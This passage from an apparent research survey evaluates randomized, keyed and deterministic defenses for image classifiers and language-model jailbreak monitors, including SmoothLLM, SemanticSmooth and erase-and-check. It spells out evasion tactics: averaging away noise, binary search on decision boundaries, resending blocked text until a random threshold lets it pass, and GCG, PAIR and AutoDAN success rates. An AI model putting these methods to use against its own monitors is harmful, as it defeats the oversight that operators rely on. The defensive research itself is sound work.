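3. At the end of the month, the operator switches to a new, unrelated key and publishes the old one.
4. Anyone who kept a text and its verdict can check that the old key matches the published hash, and then recompute the threshold.

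This proves that the operator calculated the threshold correctly, but it doesn't prove the same for the score. To check the score, an auditor has to run the monitor. In principle, the operator could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Such a proof would take much more computation for the score than for the threshold, because it would have to cover every step of running a large model.

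Publishing old keys also helps attackers. An attacker who has sent 1,000 near-copies with about the same score and saved the verdicts can use the share that passed to estimate the score to within about 0.003. Once the key is public, the attacker can compute the threshold each copy faced and see where the verdicts switch from "flag" to "pass", which narrows the estimate to within about 0.0002. The score stays the same after the key changes, as long as the operator keeps the same model. Giving old keys only to an auditor would avoid this, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

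### No test on a language model monitor

Nobody appears to have published a test of a keyed defense on a language model monitor. The closest experiments are on image classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes transforming each image with a secret key as part of classification, and assumes that the attacker knows everything else about the method. It also warns that keeping a key secret is not trivial. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) extends the approach and assumes that the attacker also has the training data. Both designs use the same key in training and afterward, so they are closer to a fixed secret than to a separate random draw for each input.

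A useful test of a monitor would compare fixed, fresh and keyed thresholds against both exact resends and near-copies. Against exact resends, the keyed threshold should do about as well on average as a secret threshold that the operator draws once and keeps. Against near-copies, it should do about as badly as a fresh threshold. If so, a determined attacker would soon get around the protection against retries, and the main reason to use a key would be to make a random monitor auditable.

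## Does noise stop attackers who learn from repeated queries?

Noise increases the number of queries an attacker needs to learn how a monitor behaves, but an attacker who can make enough queries can average the noise away. Nearly all the experiments are on image classifiers. Researchers first tried adding noise to the image, to the classifier's internal calculations or to the scores it returns. Several newer defenses mislead the attacker without randomness.

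### What a fixed boundary gives away

An attacker who has one image that a classifier allows and another that it blocks can blend the two in any proportion. These blends form a line between the two images, and the classifier's decision changes somewhere along it. To find where, the attacker submits the image halfway along the line. If the classifier blocks it, the decision changes somewhere in the half nearer the allowed image. If not, it changes somewhere in the other half. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate a change to within 1/1,024 of the line's length.

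Attackers who see only the model's decisions repeat this search many times. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacker wants to find the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. Once the attacker knows the distance in one direction, a single query at that distance shows whether another direction is better, so only the better directions need the full search.

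Noise disrupts a ten-step binary search because one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. But the attacker can send each query five times and take the majority answer. All ten steps are then right 92% of the time, for a total of 50 queries. In practice, the attacker needs somewhat more queries because wrong answers are most common close to the boundary, where the search ends.

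Attackers can also learn from the decisions of text monitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that its researchers evaded two companies' deployed classifiers with hundreds of thousands of queries. Each query returned only "allowed" or "blocked", and the researchers used accounts exempt from bans. The institute did not report testing whether randomness would have helped.

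An attacker who sees scores learns more from each query, because a score can show that a change helped even when the decision stays the same. In the simplest search, the attacker keeps each random change that lowers the score. Other attacks estimate the gradient from pairs of queries, using

*g* = [*f*(*x* + *μu*) − *f*(*x*)] / *μ* · *u*,

where *f* is the score, *x* the input, *u* a random direction and *μ* the size of the test step. The attacker averages *g* over several directions and moves the input the opposite way, which lowers the score.

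Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that score-based attacks can halve a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 100 queries, while attacks that see only decisions typically need thousands. But in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a decision-based attack called RayS was more effective than the score-based ones.

### What averaging costs

Suppose a monitor adds noise with standard deviation *s* to every score it reports. An attacker has two versions of a text whose true scores differ by *d*, and wants to know which is lower. If the attacker sends each version *n* times and averages the results, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of *s*√(2/*n*). To be about 98% sure of getting the order right, the attacker needs *d* to be twice that:

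*d* = 2*s*√(2/*n*), so *n* = 8(*s*/*d*)².

With *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.01, the attacker needs 200 queries for each version, compared with one without noise. Doubling the noise quadruples that number. Noise never makes the comparison impossible, and it doesn't change the text the attacker is looking for, which still gets past the monitor once found.

The formula can greatly overstate the cost of a whole search, because the attacker doesn't have to be right at every step. Suppose the attacker wants to bring a text's score down from 0.58 to 0.49, and every change moves the true score down or up by 0.01. The attacker queries the old and new versions each time and keeps whichever looks lower. The expected number of queries is then:

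| Share of changes that help | No noise | Noise, one reading per version | Noise, 200 readings per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 36 | 320 | 7,500 |
| One in ten | 180 | No progress | 47,000 |

When half the changes help, single readings pick the better version only 56% of the time, but that is enough to make steady progress. Careful averaging costs more than 20 times as much. When only one change in ten helps, single readings let in so many bad changes that the score drifts upward. The attacker needs more than 80 readings per version just to break even. Noise is therefore a much better defense where improvements are hard to find. (An attacker could save some queries by dropping a version as soon as it looks clearly worse.)

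How much the extra queries hinder the attacker depends on how hard they are to make. Suppose the noise affects only the reported score, so the monitor still blocks every version whose actual score is above 0.5, and the operator suspends an account after 20 blocked queries. In the harder search, the attacker would need about nine accounts without noise and more than 2,300 with it. If accounts are free and nobody suspends them, the noise only adds to the attacker's time and computing fees.

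Tests overstate the value of noise when they use an attack that hasn't been adapted to it. The standard attack loop compares each new candidate with the lowest score so far. Under noise, a text whose true score is 0.55 might once come back as 0.45, and almost every later candidate will then look worse. The search stalls because it relies on that one low score. An attacker who knows about the noise would query that text again.

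Repeating queries uses up a limited query budget. *CREDIT* (2026) makes this point about attackers who want to copy a model. If the total number of queries is fixed, sending each one *m* times leaves only 1/*m* as many different inputs to learn from, which makes the copy worse. The argument is weaker for evasion, because the attacker needs only one input that works.

### Three defenses that add noise

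In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added noise to the probabilities that a classifier returns. On 100 ImageNet images, noise with a variance of 0.0001 cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 73%, and noise with a variance of 0.01 cut it to 2%. The noise can change the top answer when two classes are nearly tied, but at a variance of 0.0001 the classifier was as accurate as before.

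They also tested attackers who averaged 10, 50 or 100 readings. Averaging defeated the noise for an attacker with full access to the model, but it did not help a black-box attacker, even when the noise had a standard deviation as small as 0.001. This is probably because the black-box attack changed the image by tiny amounts. By the formula above, an attacker who averages 100 readings at that noise level can reliably detect a difference of about 0.0003, and a tiny change to one pixel may have a smaller effect than that. An attacker could use more readings or take bigger steps, so the result is weaker evidence for the defense than it seems.

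Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the effect of step size on a defense that adds noise of size *ν* to every pixel of each image it receives. They found that the protection depends on the ratio *ν*/*μ*, the defender's noise divided by the attacker's test step. When both were 0.01, one gradient-estimating attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. An attacker can weaken the defense by taking larger steps, but only up to a point, because a big step gives a poor estimate of the gradient. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased that attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

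They prove an upper limit on the chance that noise makes a helpful change look harmful, or the reverse. Fu and colleagues object that this is of little use to the defender, since a guarantee of protection would need a lower limit.

Qin and colleagues then let the attacker average, which is the query-based form of expectation over transformation. With the total held at 10,000 queries per image, the share of attacks that failed was:

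| Attack | CIFAR-10, single readings | CIFAR-10, averages of 10 | ImageNet, single readings | ImageNet, averages of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

Averaging helped the strongest attacks most. Square, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that work, failed less than half as often with averaging. On ImageNet, averaging hurt NES, which estimates gradients and needs many steps, because it lost more from taking fewer steps than it gained from more accurate readings. Defenders have to plan for the most effective attack, which here is Square with averaging.

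Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limited effect even with unlimited queries, because it gives the average score of noisy copies of the image, not the score of the image itself. This is a weak defense of the method because the defended classifier also judges only noisy copies, so the attacker needs to lower their average score.

Noise alone stopped few attacks when each attack's step size and averaging were tuned for best performance. The Square attack failed on 11.6% of CIFAR-10 images, up from 2% without the defense, and on 10.1% of ImageNet images, up from zero. A successful attack took an average of 762 queries on CIFAR-10 instead of 137, but only 82 instead of 77 on ImageNet. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

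Noise worked better on a classifier that was already hard to attack. Adding it to an adversarially trained classifier raised Square's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.9% to 38.6% on ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by another 2 to 3.5 points. This fits the table of expected queries above, where noise multiplied the number of queries far more when helpful changes were rare.

Nguyen and colleagues moved the noise into the classifier's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the image and the answer. They argue that noise in the later layers disturbs an attacker more for the same loss of accuracy. In their test, either kind of noise lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 94.9%. After a Square attack with 10,000 queries and no averaging, the classifier was still right on 58.4% of images with noise in its hidden layers, and on 27.1% with noise in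 the image. When the attacker averaged the results of every ten queries, keeping the total at 10,000, those figures fell to 23.1% and 3.2%. The undefended classifier got 0.1% right, so noise in the hidden layers still offered some protection.

Their analysis assumes that the noise averages out, so that the random classifier's mean output equals the original classifier's output. They note that any image that fools the original therefore also fools the random version. The noise only makes these images harder to find through repeated queries.

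### Misleading the attacker without noise

Chen and colleagues designed AAA to mislead attackers about their progress without changing any decision. It alters the reported margin between the top class and the second-highest class. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals and, in its simpler "linear" version, reverses the order within each one. For the interval from 0 to 6, it reports roughly 6 minus the real margin, so a real margin of 5 appears as 1 and a real margin of 2 appears as 4. An attacker who is getting closer to the boundary sees the reported margin rise and moves away.

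An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for changes that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues therefore offered a second version, meant to confuse adaptive attackers too, in which the reported margin alternately rises and falls as the real margin shrinks. Fu and colleagues got past it with the attack described earlier, which switches direction whenever progress stops. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) calls this the Pendulum attack and reports that it raised attackers' success against AAA by more than 35%.

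Dashtbani and colleagues blame AAA's determinism and propose a random alternative, Random Logit Scaling. It multiplies all of a classifier's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a random number drawn for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the top class for the same image may be barely ahead on one query and have a probability near 1 on the next.

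Fu and colleagues kept the defense deterministic and changed its shape. Their Dashed Line Defense also divides the margin into intervals, but it cuts each one into narrow stripes that alternate between two rules. With their settings, a real margin *m* between 0 and 6 appears as either

1.8 + 0.7*m* or 1.8 − 0.3*m*,

depending on the stripe. Suppose a change reduces the real margin from 4.15 to 4.0. The first value falls in a stripe with the upper rule and appears as 4.7, and the second falls in a stripe with the lower rule and appears as 0.6. The attacker accepts what looks like a huge improvement. From then on, every smaller margin in the interval appears as more than 0.6, so real progress always looks like a setback. Reversing direction doesn't help much, because the attacker then gets caught on the other rule.

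They tested four attack tactics based on Square, with 2,500 queries per image, on 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier originally got right. For one of the three classifiers, its accuracy under attack was:

| Defense | Standard attack | Attack that reverses direction | Worst of the four tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Noise added to the image | 53.8% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
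| AAA, linear version | 79.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| AAA, wave version | 61.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense, fixed | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense, random | 76.9% | 78.6% | 66.6% |

The last row is a variant that picks one of the two rules at random for each query. It did as well as the fixed version, but only because none of the four tactics repeated a query. Fu and colleagues reject it because an attacker can resend the same image until two different margins come back. The larger margin must come from the upper rule, which always falls when the real margin falls, so the attacker can follow that margin and ignore the other. Fu and colleagues say this takes an average of five queries per image when both rules are equally likely. It actually takes three, since the attacker needs one query to see the first value and an average of two more to see the other.

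A deterministic defense withstood the attack that beat AAA, so determinism did not cause AAA's failure, as Dashtbani and colleagues suggest. Making that defense random would have created a new weakness.

The fixed version may be weaker than its results in the table suggest. Its worst result came from simulated annealing, a tactic that sometimes accepts changes that look harmful. This is a poor attack, since it left even the undefended classifier with 61.5% accuracy, and a better one might do more damage. An attacker could also probably see both rules by sending near-copies of an image, because the stripes are only 0.12 wide. Near-copies defeat a keyed threshold in much the same way, but none of the four tactics used them.

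*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents another deterministic defense. AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh, one of the colleagues, had also worked on Random Logit Scaling. Gradient Confusion uses the classifier's gradients to find the direction that would help an attacker most. It then adjusts the reported probabilities so that the attacker's estimate points elsewhere, without changing the top answer. Like Ullah and Khojasteh, Javeri and colleagues argue that averaging cannot remove a distortion that is the same every time.

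On CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion reduced the success rate of one version of the Square attack from 99.4% to 30.7%. AAA reduced it to 43.4%, Random Logit Scaling to 47.3%, and noise added to the logits to 64.1%. Gradient Confusion did not reduce accuracy, but it added about 15% to the running time and distorted the reported probabilities more than the other defenses did.

The comparison under adaptive attack is less convincing. Javeri and colleagues tried averaging ten readings and the Pendulum attack on an ImageNet classifier, and reported whichever attack did better against each defense. The attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% against AAA. But the ordinary Square attack had already succeeded 33.8% of the time against Gradient Confusion on the same classifier. Gradient Confusion gives the same answer every time, so averaging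 only wastes queries and was not a serious test of it. If 33.8% is the right figure, its lead over Random Logit Scaling could be due to chance in a test on 1,000 images. Nobody knows yet how well Gradient Confusion would do against an attack designed for it.

### What carries over to text monitors

The arithmetic of averaging applies unchanged to text, because it depends only on the noise and the difference between two scores. The values are likely to differ, though, because replacing a word usually affects a score more than changing a pixel slightly. If a typical rewording moves the score by 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker needs only eight readings of each version. But most rewordings of a harmful request either leave it harmful or spoil its meaning, so changes that help the attacker may be rarer, which favors the defender.

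Defenses that only distort scores are mostly unnecessary for a chatbot. AAA, the Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion don't change the classifier's decision, so they do nothing against an attacker who sees only decisions. Chen and colleagues designed AAA for services whose users need to know how confident the classifier is. A chatbot's users don't need to see its monitor's score, so the operator can withhold it. Distorting scores might still help a company that sells a monitor and returns scores to its customers, since an attacker could sign up as a customer.

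Once the score is hidden, only noise that affects the decision can slow the attacker down, and some evidence suggests that it does. Nguyen and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier against SignFlip, an attack that uses only the model's decisions. Accuracy under attack was 6.4% with no defense, 5.7% with AAA, 76.5% with noise in the hidden layers and 86.0% with noise in the image. They did not report results for a version of SignFlip that repeats its queries, so the two figures for noise are probably too high.

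Noise in a text monitor's decisions can also help the attacker. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 0.5 always blocks texts that score 0.58 and 0.55, so the attacker cannot tell which is closer to passing. If the monitor draws its threshold at random between 0.4 and 0.6 for each query, the first text passes 10% of the time and the second 25%. About 50 queries of each are enough to tell them apart, so repeated queries gradually reveal the scores even though the monitor returns only decisions.

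The attacker may not need to learn anything by then, because both texts will already have passed several times. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the altered image fools the random classifier on most runs. That standard makes sense for an image that has to work reliably, but a jailbreaker may need only one success. Suppose a monitor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score before comparing it with 0.5. Finding a version that scores below 0.5 before noise is added would take hundreds or thousands of queries, but the original text, which scores 0.58, passes 5.5% of the time. An attacker who keeps resending it will get through after about 18 tries on average.

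## Does voting over randomly altered prompts protect a language model?

Voting over many randomly altered copies of a text makes it less likely that a randomized defense will let through something it usually blocks. This works very well against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, but less well against attacks written in ordinary language, because a few typos don't change what a text means.

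### Randomized smoothing for images

Randomized smoothing comes from research on image classifiers, where each copy has random noise added to it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change to the image this vote can withstand. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of noisy copies that get the most common answer and the runner-up. No change smaller than *R* can alter the outcome, where

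*R* = (*σ* / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). If *σ* is 0.5 and 90% of the copies get the right answer, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. (The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1.)

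The proof uses the classifier that would help the attacker most. Changing the image shifts all the noisy copies together, and the shift does the most harm when the decision boundary is straight and at right angles to it. In the example, a change of 0.5 shifts the copies by one standard deviation, which lowers the share of correct copies from 90% to 61% at worst. A change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the correct answer is no longer guaranteed to win the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

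On ImageNet, one classifier labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With heavier noise, 12% of images had a certified radius of at least 3. For scale, a change of size 1 could alter 100 pixels by a tenth of their range each.

A program can't try all possible noise, so it estimates the shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image and kept the risk of a wrong certificate below 0.1%. At that level of risk, even if all the copies agree, the largest radius the program can certify is about 1.5*σ* with 100 copies and about 3.8*σ* with 100,000. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

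The certificate protects an ideal classifier that counts votes over all possible noise. This classifier is deterministic, and randomness enters only because the program has to estimate its answer from samples. The estimate is reliable if the attacker chose the image without knowing the noise. If the program always reuses the same 100 noise patterns and the attacker knows them, the attacker can look for a small change that gets most of those 100 copies misclassified, even though 80% of all possible copies would still be classified correctly. Fixed, known noise therefore voids the certificate, although the method of Ahmadi and colleagues can restore a guarantee with enough draws.

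### SmoothLLM votes over typos

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the idea to jailbreaks, with typos in place of noise. Their defense works as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. In each copy, change *q*% of the characters at random. One version replaces scattered characters, another inserts new ones, and a third overwrites one continuous stretch.
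3. Send every copy to the model, and have a judge decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half the responses are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the safe responses at random.

They designed it mainly against GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string of nonsense characters. When the attacker adds this string to a harmful request, the model complies. Such strings are fragile. With more than six copies and scattered replacements, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. (Both are small open models from 2023.)

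PAIR is a different kind of attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. Robey and colleagues compared both attacks on a standard set of harmful requests, using ten copies with 5% of the characters changed. They also tested a perplexity filter, a deterministic check that blocks text a language model finds very improbable. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

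| Attack and defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defense | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defense | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

The fixed filter stopped GCG as well as SmoothLLM did, without running the model ten times. SmoothLLM stopped more PAIR attacks than the filter did, but it still let through almost half of them on Vicuna.

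Typos also make harmless requests harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, even with a vote over 20 copies. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Their judge counted such replies as jailbreaks because they contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so some of the recorded jailbreaks were not real.

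The test against an adaptive attacker was weak. GCG needs gradients, and SmoothLLM has none that an attacker can use, because it replaces characters at random and then takes a vote. Robey and colleagues therefore ran GCG on a substitute that changes tokens instead of characters, and tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than ones made for an undefended model. That may only mean that the substitute was a poor approximation of SmoothLLM, since defenses without useful gradients have often looked strong until someone attacked them another way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing attacks on random defenses by fixing the randomness and confirming that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Robey and colleagues do not report such a check.

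PAIR does not need gradients, so an attacker can run it directly against the defended system. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Vicuna defended by SmoothLLM in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. PAIR succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 52% for prompts it had prepared against the undefended model.

### What the certificate for text assumes

SmoothLLM has a certificate too, but it depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues assume that an adversarial string always fails once *k* or more of its characters change, and always works if fewer change. From this they calculate *a*, the chance that a single altered copy gets a safe response. The chance that the whole vote is safe is then the chance that at least half of the *N* copies are safe:

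P(safe) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) · *a*ᵗ · (1 − *a*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every *t* from *N*/2 to *N*.

Here C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose which *t* copies are safe.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it does not hold. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell exponentially and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with *k* scattered replacements, the curve that fitted best was

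success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

They explain the shape by supposing an attack depends on a few critical characters. Each random change has some chance of hitting one, so the chance of missing them all shrinks by the same factor with every change. The 0.013 represents attacks that work regardless of the changes. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and leveled off higher, because its prompts depend on meaning rather than exact characters.

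Their revised certificate allows for this by assuming that an attack still works with probability at most *ε* after *k* or more changes. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are the adversarial string, and the defense replaces 10% of all characters. They set *ε* at 0.05, and the curve then gives *k* = 6. Of the 24 replacements, an average of 10 fall in the adversarial string, and at least 6 do so 97.8% of the time. A single copy is therefore safe with probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 0.93. The formula for the vote gives these results:

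| Copies | Safe on one submission | Safe on all of 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 99.8% |

Two copies stop more attacks than three because a tie counts as safe, so an attack has to win both votes out of two but only two votes out of three. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for an operator who wants to stop at least 95% of attacks. Two would be enough if each attacker had only one try, but an operator who expects retries has good reason to use ten.

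The table is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the 5% applies to each attack separately. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated that figure from averages over many prompts. Suppose 93% of attacks always fail when altered and the other 7% always work. Altered copies are still safe 93% of the time on average, but the vote does not stop any of the 7%, however many copies it includes. An attacker can find one that works by trying several different strings.

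The 5% may also be too low. The fitted curve starts at about 31% for unaltered prompts, so most of the prompts in the average probably never worked. Of those that did, about 14% could still work after six changes. If *ε* were 0.14, the chance of withstanding 100 submissions would fall from 99.8% to 83% with ten copies, and from 23% to 0.1% with three.

Finally, Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't know the seeds and can't adjust the string in response to what happens to the altered copies. An attacker who could adapt would look for strings that survive typos, and values of *k* and *ε* measured on ordinary GCG strings would not apply to them. Operators should therefore treat the certificate as a forecast for familiar attacks. It is weaker than the guarantee for images, which holds for every change within the radius.

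### Rewriting the prompt instead of damaging it

Later defenses change the wording of the prompt and try to keep its meaning. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, have a language model rewrite each copy before the vote. It might correct spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, summarize the prompt or translate it into French. A small trained network selects rewrites to suit the prompt. For jailbreaks it mostly selects summaries and reformatting, which can remove the fictional story that many jailbreaks depend on. For harmless prompts it more often selects lighter changes, such as spelling corrections.

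This method, SemanticSmooth, did much less damage to ordinary use. On a test of following instructions, Vicuna scored 46.8% without a defense, 44.2% with SemanticSmooth and 18.7% with the version of SmoothLLM that replaces scattered characters. Ji and colleagues also compared attacks prepared against the undefended model with adaptive ones run directly against each defended system. One of the attacks was AutoDAN, which improves handwritten jailbreaks by recombining the most successful ones. On Vicuna, the success rates were:

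| Defense | PAIR, prepared | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, prepared | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| SemanticSmooth | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

The adaptive attacks started from scratch, so they did worse against the undefended model than the prepared attacks did. SemanticSmooth stopped 80% of the prepared PAIR attacks but cut the success of the adaptive ones by only a little over half. Its network was also trained on examples of GCG and PAIR, so it may do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

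Lin and colleagues' Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing combines both approaches. It first damages each copy of the prompt with random changes to characters or words, then rewrites the copy into normal text and sends it to the model. If more than half the copies get an answer, the defense answers the original question. Otherwise, it returns one of the refusals. Lin and colleagues argue that a model may respond unpredictably to heavily damaged text because such text is unlike its training data, and that the rewriting removes this problem.

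On Vicuna, adaptive PAIR attacks succeeded 22% of the time against this defense, compared with 28% against SemanticSmooth and 60% against SmoothLLM. Accuracy at following instructions fell only from 38.1% to 36.7%. But PAIR was the only adaptive attack in the test, and it treats the defense as a black box. An attacker who knew the design could test prompts against the rewriting step and look for requests that still work after being summarized. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that learns and combines jailbreak strategies, succeeded 38% of the time even though Lin and colleagues had prepared its prompts against an undefended model.

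The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about the vote. To be at least 95% sure that a vote over ten copies comes out safe, the theorem requires a single altered copy to be safe at least 89% of the time, though by the exact formula about 70% is enough. The theorem does not limit how far an attacker can lower a copy's chance of being safe, so it guarantees a safe vote only if nearly all the copies are safe.

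Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, alter the numbers that represent each token inside the model, not the text. Their method, RESTA, adds noise to these numbers in ten copies of the prompt and chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the response by vote. The model then finishes the response from the unaltered prompt, because a response that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. On Vicuna, RESTA reduced GCG's success rate from 94% to 2% and PAIR's from 84% to 30%. At that noise level, instruction-following accuracy fell from 47% to 27.5%. The attack prompts came from a public collection, so these results don't show how well RESTA would work against an attacker who targets it.

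The models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models refuse more of the old attacks without an added defense, and the attacks that succeed against them may well be the ones that still work after rewording.

### Checking every deletion

A defense can avoid randomness by trying every alteration of some kind. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this with deletions. In its simplest form, it deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

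Suppose an attacker adds a string of 15 tokens to a request that the filter recognizes as harmful. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags it. If the filter is deterministic, this holds for every added string of up to 20 tokens, no matter how often the attacker resends the prompt or how much they know about the defense.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, not only at the end. A prompt of 100 tokens has 166,751 versions with up to three tokens deleted. A random variant saves time by checking only a sample of the versions, but it gives up the certificate. If it checks 30% of them and only one would reveal the harmful request, the attack passes 70% of the time. In practice, several versions usually look harmful, so the attack passes less often, but an attacker can retry until the sample misses them all.

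The deterministic certificate also covers only added tokens. PAIR rewrites the prompt, so deleting tokens can't recover the plain request. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded against erase-and-check only 2% of the time with prepared prompts, but 60% of the time when it attacked the defended system directly. Adaptive PAIR attacks succeeded 28% of the time. A defense with a valid certificate can therefore still fail against most attempts of a kind that the certificate doesn't cover.

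Repeated checks also cause false alarms, because the filter can make a mistake on each one. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 19% of harmless prompts after 21 checks. The mistakes are not really independent, but Vicuna's score for following instructions still fell from 46.8% to 22.9% in Ji and colleagues' tests.

Derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced for images in 2020, still takes a vote, but over every possible alteration instead of a random sample. It protects against an attacker who can change one small patch of an image, for example with a sticker on a road sign. The classifier sees only a narrow vertical band of the image and votes once for each position of the band. On an image 32 pixels wide, with bands 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 8 of the 32 bands. If 25 bands vote for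 one class and 7 for another, the patch can at worst change the count to 17 against 15, so the first class still wins. Because the count is exact, the guarantee doesn't require secrecy or fresh random draws.

### Does the protection come from the vote or from the unpredictability?

Most of the protection against tested attacks seems to come from altering the prompt rather than the voting. Lin and colleagues found that GCG succeeded against their defense on Llama 2 at most 1% of the time with two altered copies of the prompt and at most 0.8% with ten, compared with 49.4% without a defense. Ji and colleagues compared paraphrasing the prompt once with voting over several paraphrases. On Vicuna, adaptive PAIR attacks succeeded 70% of the time against the single paraphrase and 64% against the vote, while AutoDAN succeeded 60% and 66% of the time, respectively. When Hase and colleagues kept RESTA's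 vote but replaced its noise with typos, GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 44%.

Voting mainly makes the outcome more consistent, which protects against retries when most altered copies are safe but helps the attacker when most are not. If 60% of the altered copies of a PAIR prompt still produce a jailbreak, the attack gets through 63% of the time with a vote over ten copies and 98% of the time with a vote over 101.

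In image experiments by Lucas and colleagues, voting with fixed noise worked about as well as voting with fresh noise, so unpredictability mattered little. It may matter more when the defense replaces characters in a prompt, as SmoothLLM does. An attacker who knew which characters SmoothLLM would replace in each of ten copies would need the attack to work in only six of them. If 10% of the characters are replaced in each copy, about 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the positions stay unchanged in all six. The attacker could try to put the characters the attack depends on in those positions and filler in the rest. Nobody appears to have tested this.

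The alterations must be secret to prevent that attack, but they don't have to be fresh for each query, so a keyed version would be enough. An attacker could still get new alterations by submitting near-copies of a prompt, but the vote would make this much less useful. If each altered copy of an attack is safe 93% of the time, a vote over ten copies would fail for about one near-copy in 48,000.

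## Do defenses that keep changing their configuration hold up?

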